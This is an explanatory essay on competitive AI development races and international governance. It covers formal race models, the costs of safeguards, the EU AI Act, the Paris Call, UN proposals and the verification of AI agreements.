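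*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal version. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

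In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). The chance of a disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

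Armstrong and colleagues give similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, the chances of a disaster are:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Then only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team seldom beats many others. Reducing enmity between teams always helps. With five teams that know nothing about capability, halving enmity lowers the chance of a disaster from 60 to 20 per cent.

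More surprisingly, the danger in the model is lowest when teams know nothing about capability. They may still cut their precautions, but a leading team cuts further when it can see a rival close behind. This seems to count against making developers disclose what their systems can do, but not against letting them check each other's precautions, which the model doesn't cover. Such checks might reduce the danger, because each team could stop cutting once it saw that the others had stopped.

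The model leaves out a lot. Teams choose their safety level once and can't respond as the race develops, they all dislike each other equally, and a losing team's AI can do no harm. It includes no government that could bind some of the teams. Most importantly, the scoring rule makes every precaution slow a team down, so we can't use the model to estimate how much real precautions slow a team down.

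*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a newer model in which a disaster at any laboratory can ruin all of them. Three racing laboratories get through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down partway, which helps, but much less than the common rule would. Gan's main figures assume a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, which is another group's judgement, not a measurement.

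Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the common pace if they all published their discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead. This is compatible with the older result that a team hurries when it knows a rival is close behind, since sharing the discoveries themselves removes the reward for hurrying. Gan acknowledges that real laboratories publish late and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

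*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some evidence, from people playing a simplified race. Players responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A game is very different from decision-making in a company or government, but the result suggests that the leading country is better placed to adopt safeguards first, and that its rivals may take more risks if it pulls further ahead.

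### What safeguards cost

The claim that "rivals will not regulate, so we cannot" depends on safeguards holding back the country that adopts them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off, but notes that this holds only if safety work slows the growth of capability.

Some safeguards hardly slow AI development. In an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, removing material on dangerous biology from the training data added less than 1 per cent to the computing used. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, they would offset that increase in about three days.

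Other safeguards reduce a model's usefulness more. Anthropic's new filter on Fable interrupted harmless programming more often, which gave some customers a reason to leave. One attempt to make refusals hard to remove damaged the model's general ability so badly that no company could have sold it. There are few good measurements of how much a full set of safeguards disadvantages a leading developer, so people on both sides of this argument are partly guessing.

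Filters on a public product also don't slow the developer's own research, because its staff can use the model without them. They don't weaken the armed forces either, if the law exempts military use. A government that has written such an exemption therefore can't easily object that filters on civilian chatbots would make it lose an arms race. Its companies might still lose customers abroad, which would be a real commercial cost.

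The argument is much stronger against rules that slow development itself. In Gan's model, making every laboratory devote a quarter of its computing to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent, while making them all slow down lowers it to 4 per cent. If that is even roughly right, the less burdensome safeguards give less protection against loss of control than a shared slowdown does. A country that slowed down alone would then bear most of the burden for a small part of the benefit.

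The delay from a partial slowdown may be shorter than people expect. Gan calculates that a laboratory that halved the share of its computing used for research would take 22 months instead of 18, because it would reach the later stages with more and better equipment. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing takes people and computers away from safety research and leaves less time to solve the problems that make the race dangerous.

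The claim about rivals is also only partly true. China already requires specific safeguards in AI services for its own public. But it has not agreed with the United States on limits for the most capable systems, and both governments have been reluctant to do so. In early October 2026, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down such cooperation despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

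### Selling to countries with rules

A government can get foreign companies to follow its rules by making compliance a condition of selling in its market. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever it is based, and fines can depend on the company's worldwide sales. In 2025 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

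A safeguard required in one market is more likely to benefit the rest of the world if it is built into the model than if it is added as a filter. American software companies avoided making two versions of their encryption, and an AI developer is similarly unlikely to train a separate model just for Europe. If EU law required it to leave some biology out of the training data, customers in Brazil would probably get the same model. But a developer can switch a filter on for one country and off for another, just as Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption only in Britain.

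Controlling access to its market gives a government little power over a developer that doesn't want customers in that country or that gives its model away. It gives the government no power over foreign armies, which do not need permission to sell anything.

### The Paris Call and the United Nations

On 9 November 2026 President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to building ways of shutting down models "within their control", even during training and internal use. That goes further than many laws, which apply only once a product goes on sale, but it can't cover copies that other people have downloaded. Developers also acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards from open-weight models, but promise no specific action. The signatories plan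 a common way of testing models and faster warnings about serious incidents, but the text doesn't mention military use.

The Dutch government lists nine governments, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, as signatories of the declaration. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reports in *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* that the declaration remains open to new signatories, which probably explains the difference.

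Those who did not sign matter more, because they include the United States, whose treasury secretary took part, as well as China, Google and Meta. The declaration therefore lacks the two countries with about nine tenths of the computing power for the most capable AI. Stanciuc also reports that it sets no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power.

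Google and Meta had signed a different promise in September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, and expects the race to continue as before. Together, the two documents cover most of the leading American developers, but neither binds a Chinese developer.

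The United Nations has a better claim to speak for everyone. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.

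A year is very little time. The Council of Europe's AI convention, negotiated among countries that mostly get on, was still not in force about two years after its adoption. A modest agreement on reporting accidents might be possible within a year, since Guterres also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, and countries can share that information without giving up much.

Participants at the Barbados summit also proposed shared regional pools of chips to give each country a basic amount of computing power, which could attract countries with no AI industry. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offered its members help with civilian nuclear power. Sharing chips could bring in many governments, but not the two that already have most of them.

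### Checking an agreement

Rivals will not rely for long on each other's promises about AI unless they can check them. Inspectors would have to find the large data centres, count the chips and work out what they were doing. Checks built into the chips might eventually help, if the country that made the chips had agreed to include them.

Military data centres are the hardest part of this. Guterres told the Security Council that the line between civilian and military technology was blurring, and called for common methods of verifying AI risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The easiest treaty to sign would exempt military sites, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in effect does for the weapons programmes of five countries. But civilian and military sites use the same AI chips, so a government could move chips to an exempt base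 after inspectors had left.

A small military data centre would be easy to hide. Each Nvidia H100 chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, so the 3,200 needed for a three-month training run of 10²⁵ operations would use about 4.5 megawatts. That could go unnoticed within the ordinary electricity use of a large base. A run ten times as big in the same time would need about 45 megawatts, which would be much harder to conceal.

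A narrower exemption would let inspectors count a military's chips without seeing what they compute. The United States and Russia accepted similar inspections under the New START treaty. Until 2020, their inspectors visited each other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year and counted warheads under covers that hid their design. Counting chips would limit how much AI an army could train or run, but only if the army had no chips elsewhere. It would not reveal whether the army was training something dangerous.

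Finding out what the chips compute would require much more trust, or a technical method that both sides believed in. From 1994 to 2005, American and Russian scientists worked together on nuclear warhead security and on ways to verify disarmament, sharing methods while keeping their designs secret. AI researchers could begin the same way, by designing the checks together before either government had agreed to use them.

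Some proposals rely on threats instead of inspectors. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) mentions work on how the United States and China might enforce an agreement by threatening to sabotage each other's AI programmes. These threats would at least apply to military sites as well as civilian ones. But a government would need to know that its rival was cheating before it acted, and the paper assumes that outsiders learn what a company's internal models can do only after a delay. The delay could be much longer for a military model, which its owner may never release, and a mistaken attack on a military data centre could start a war.
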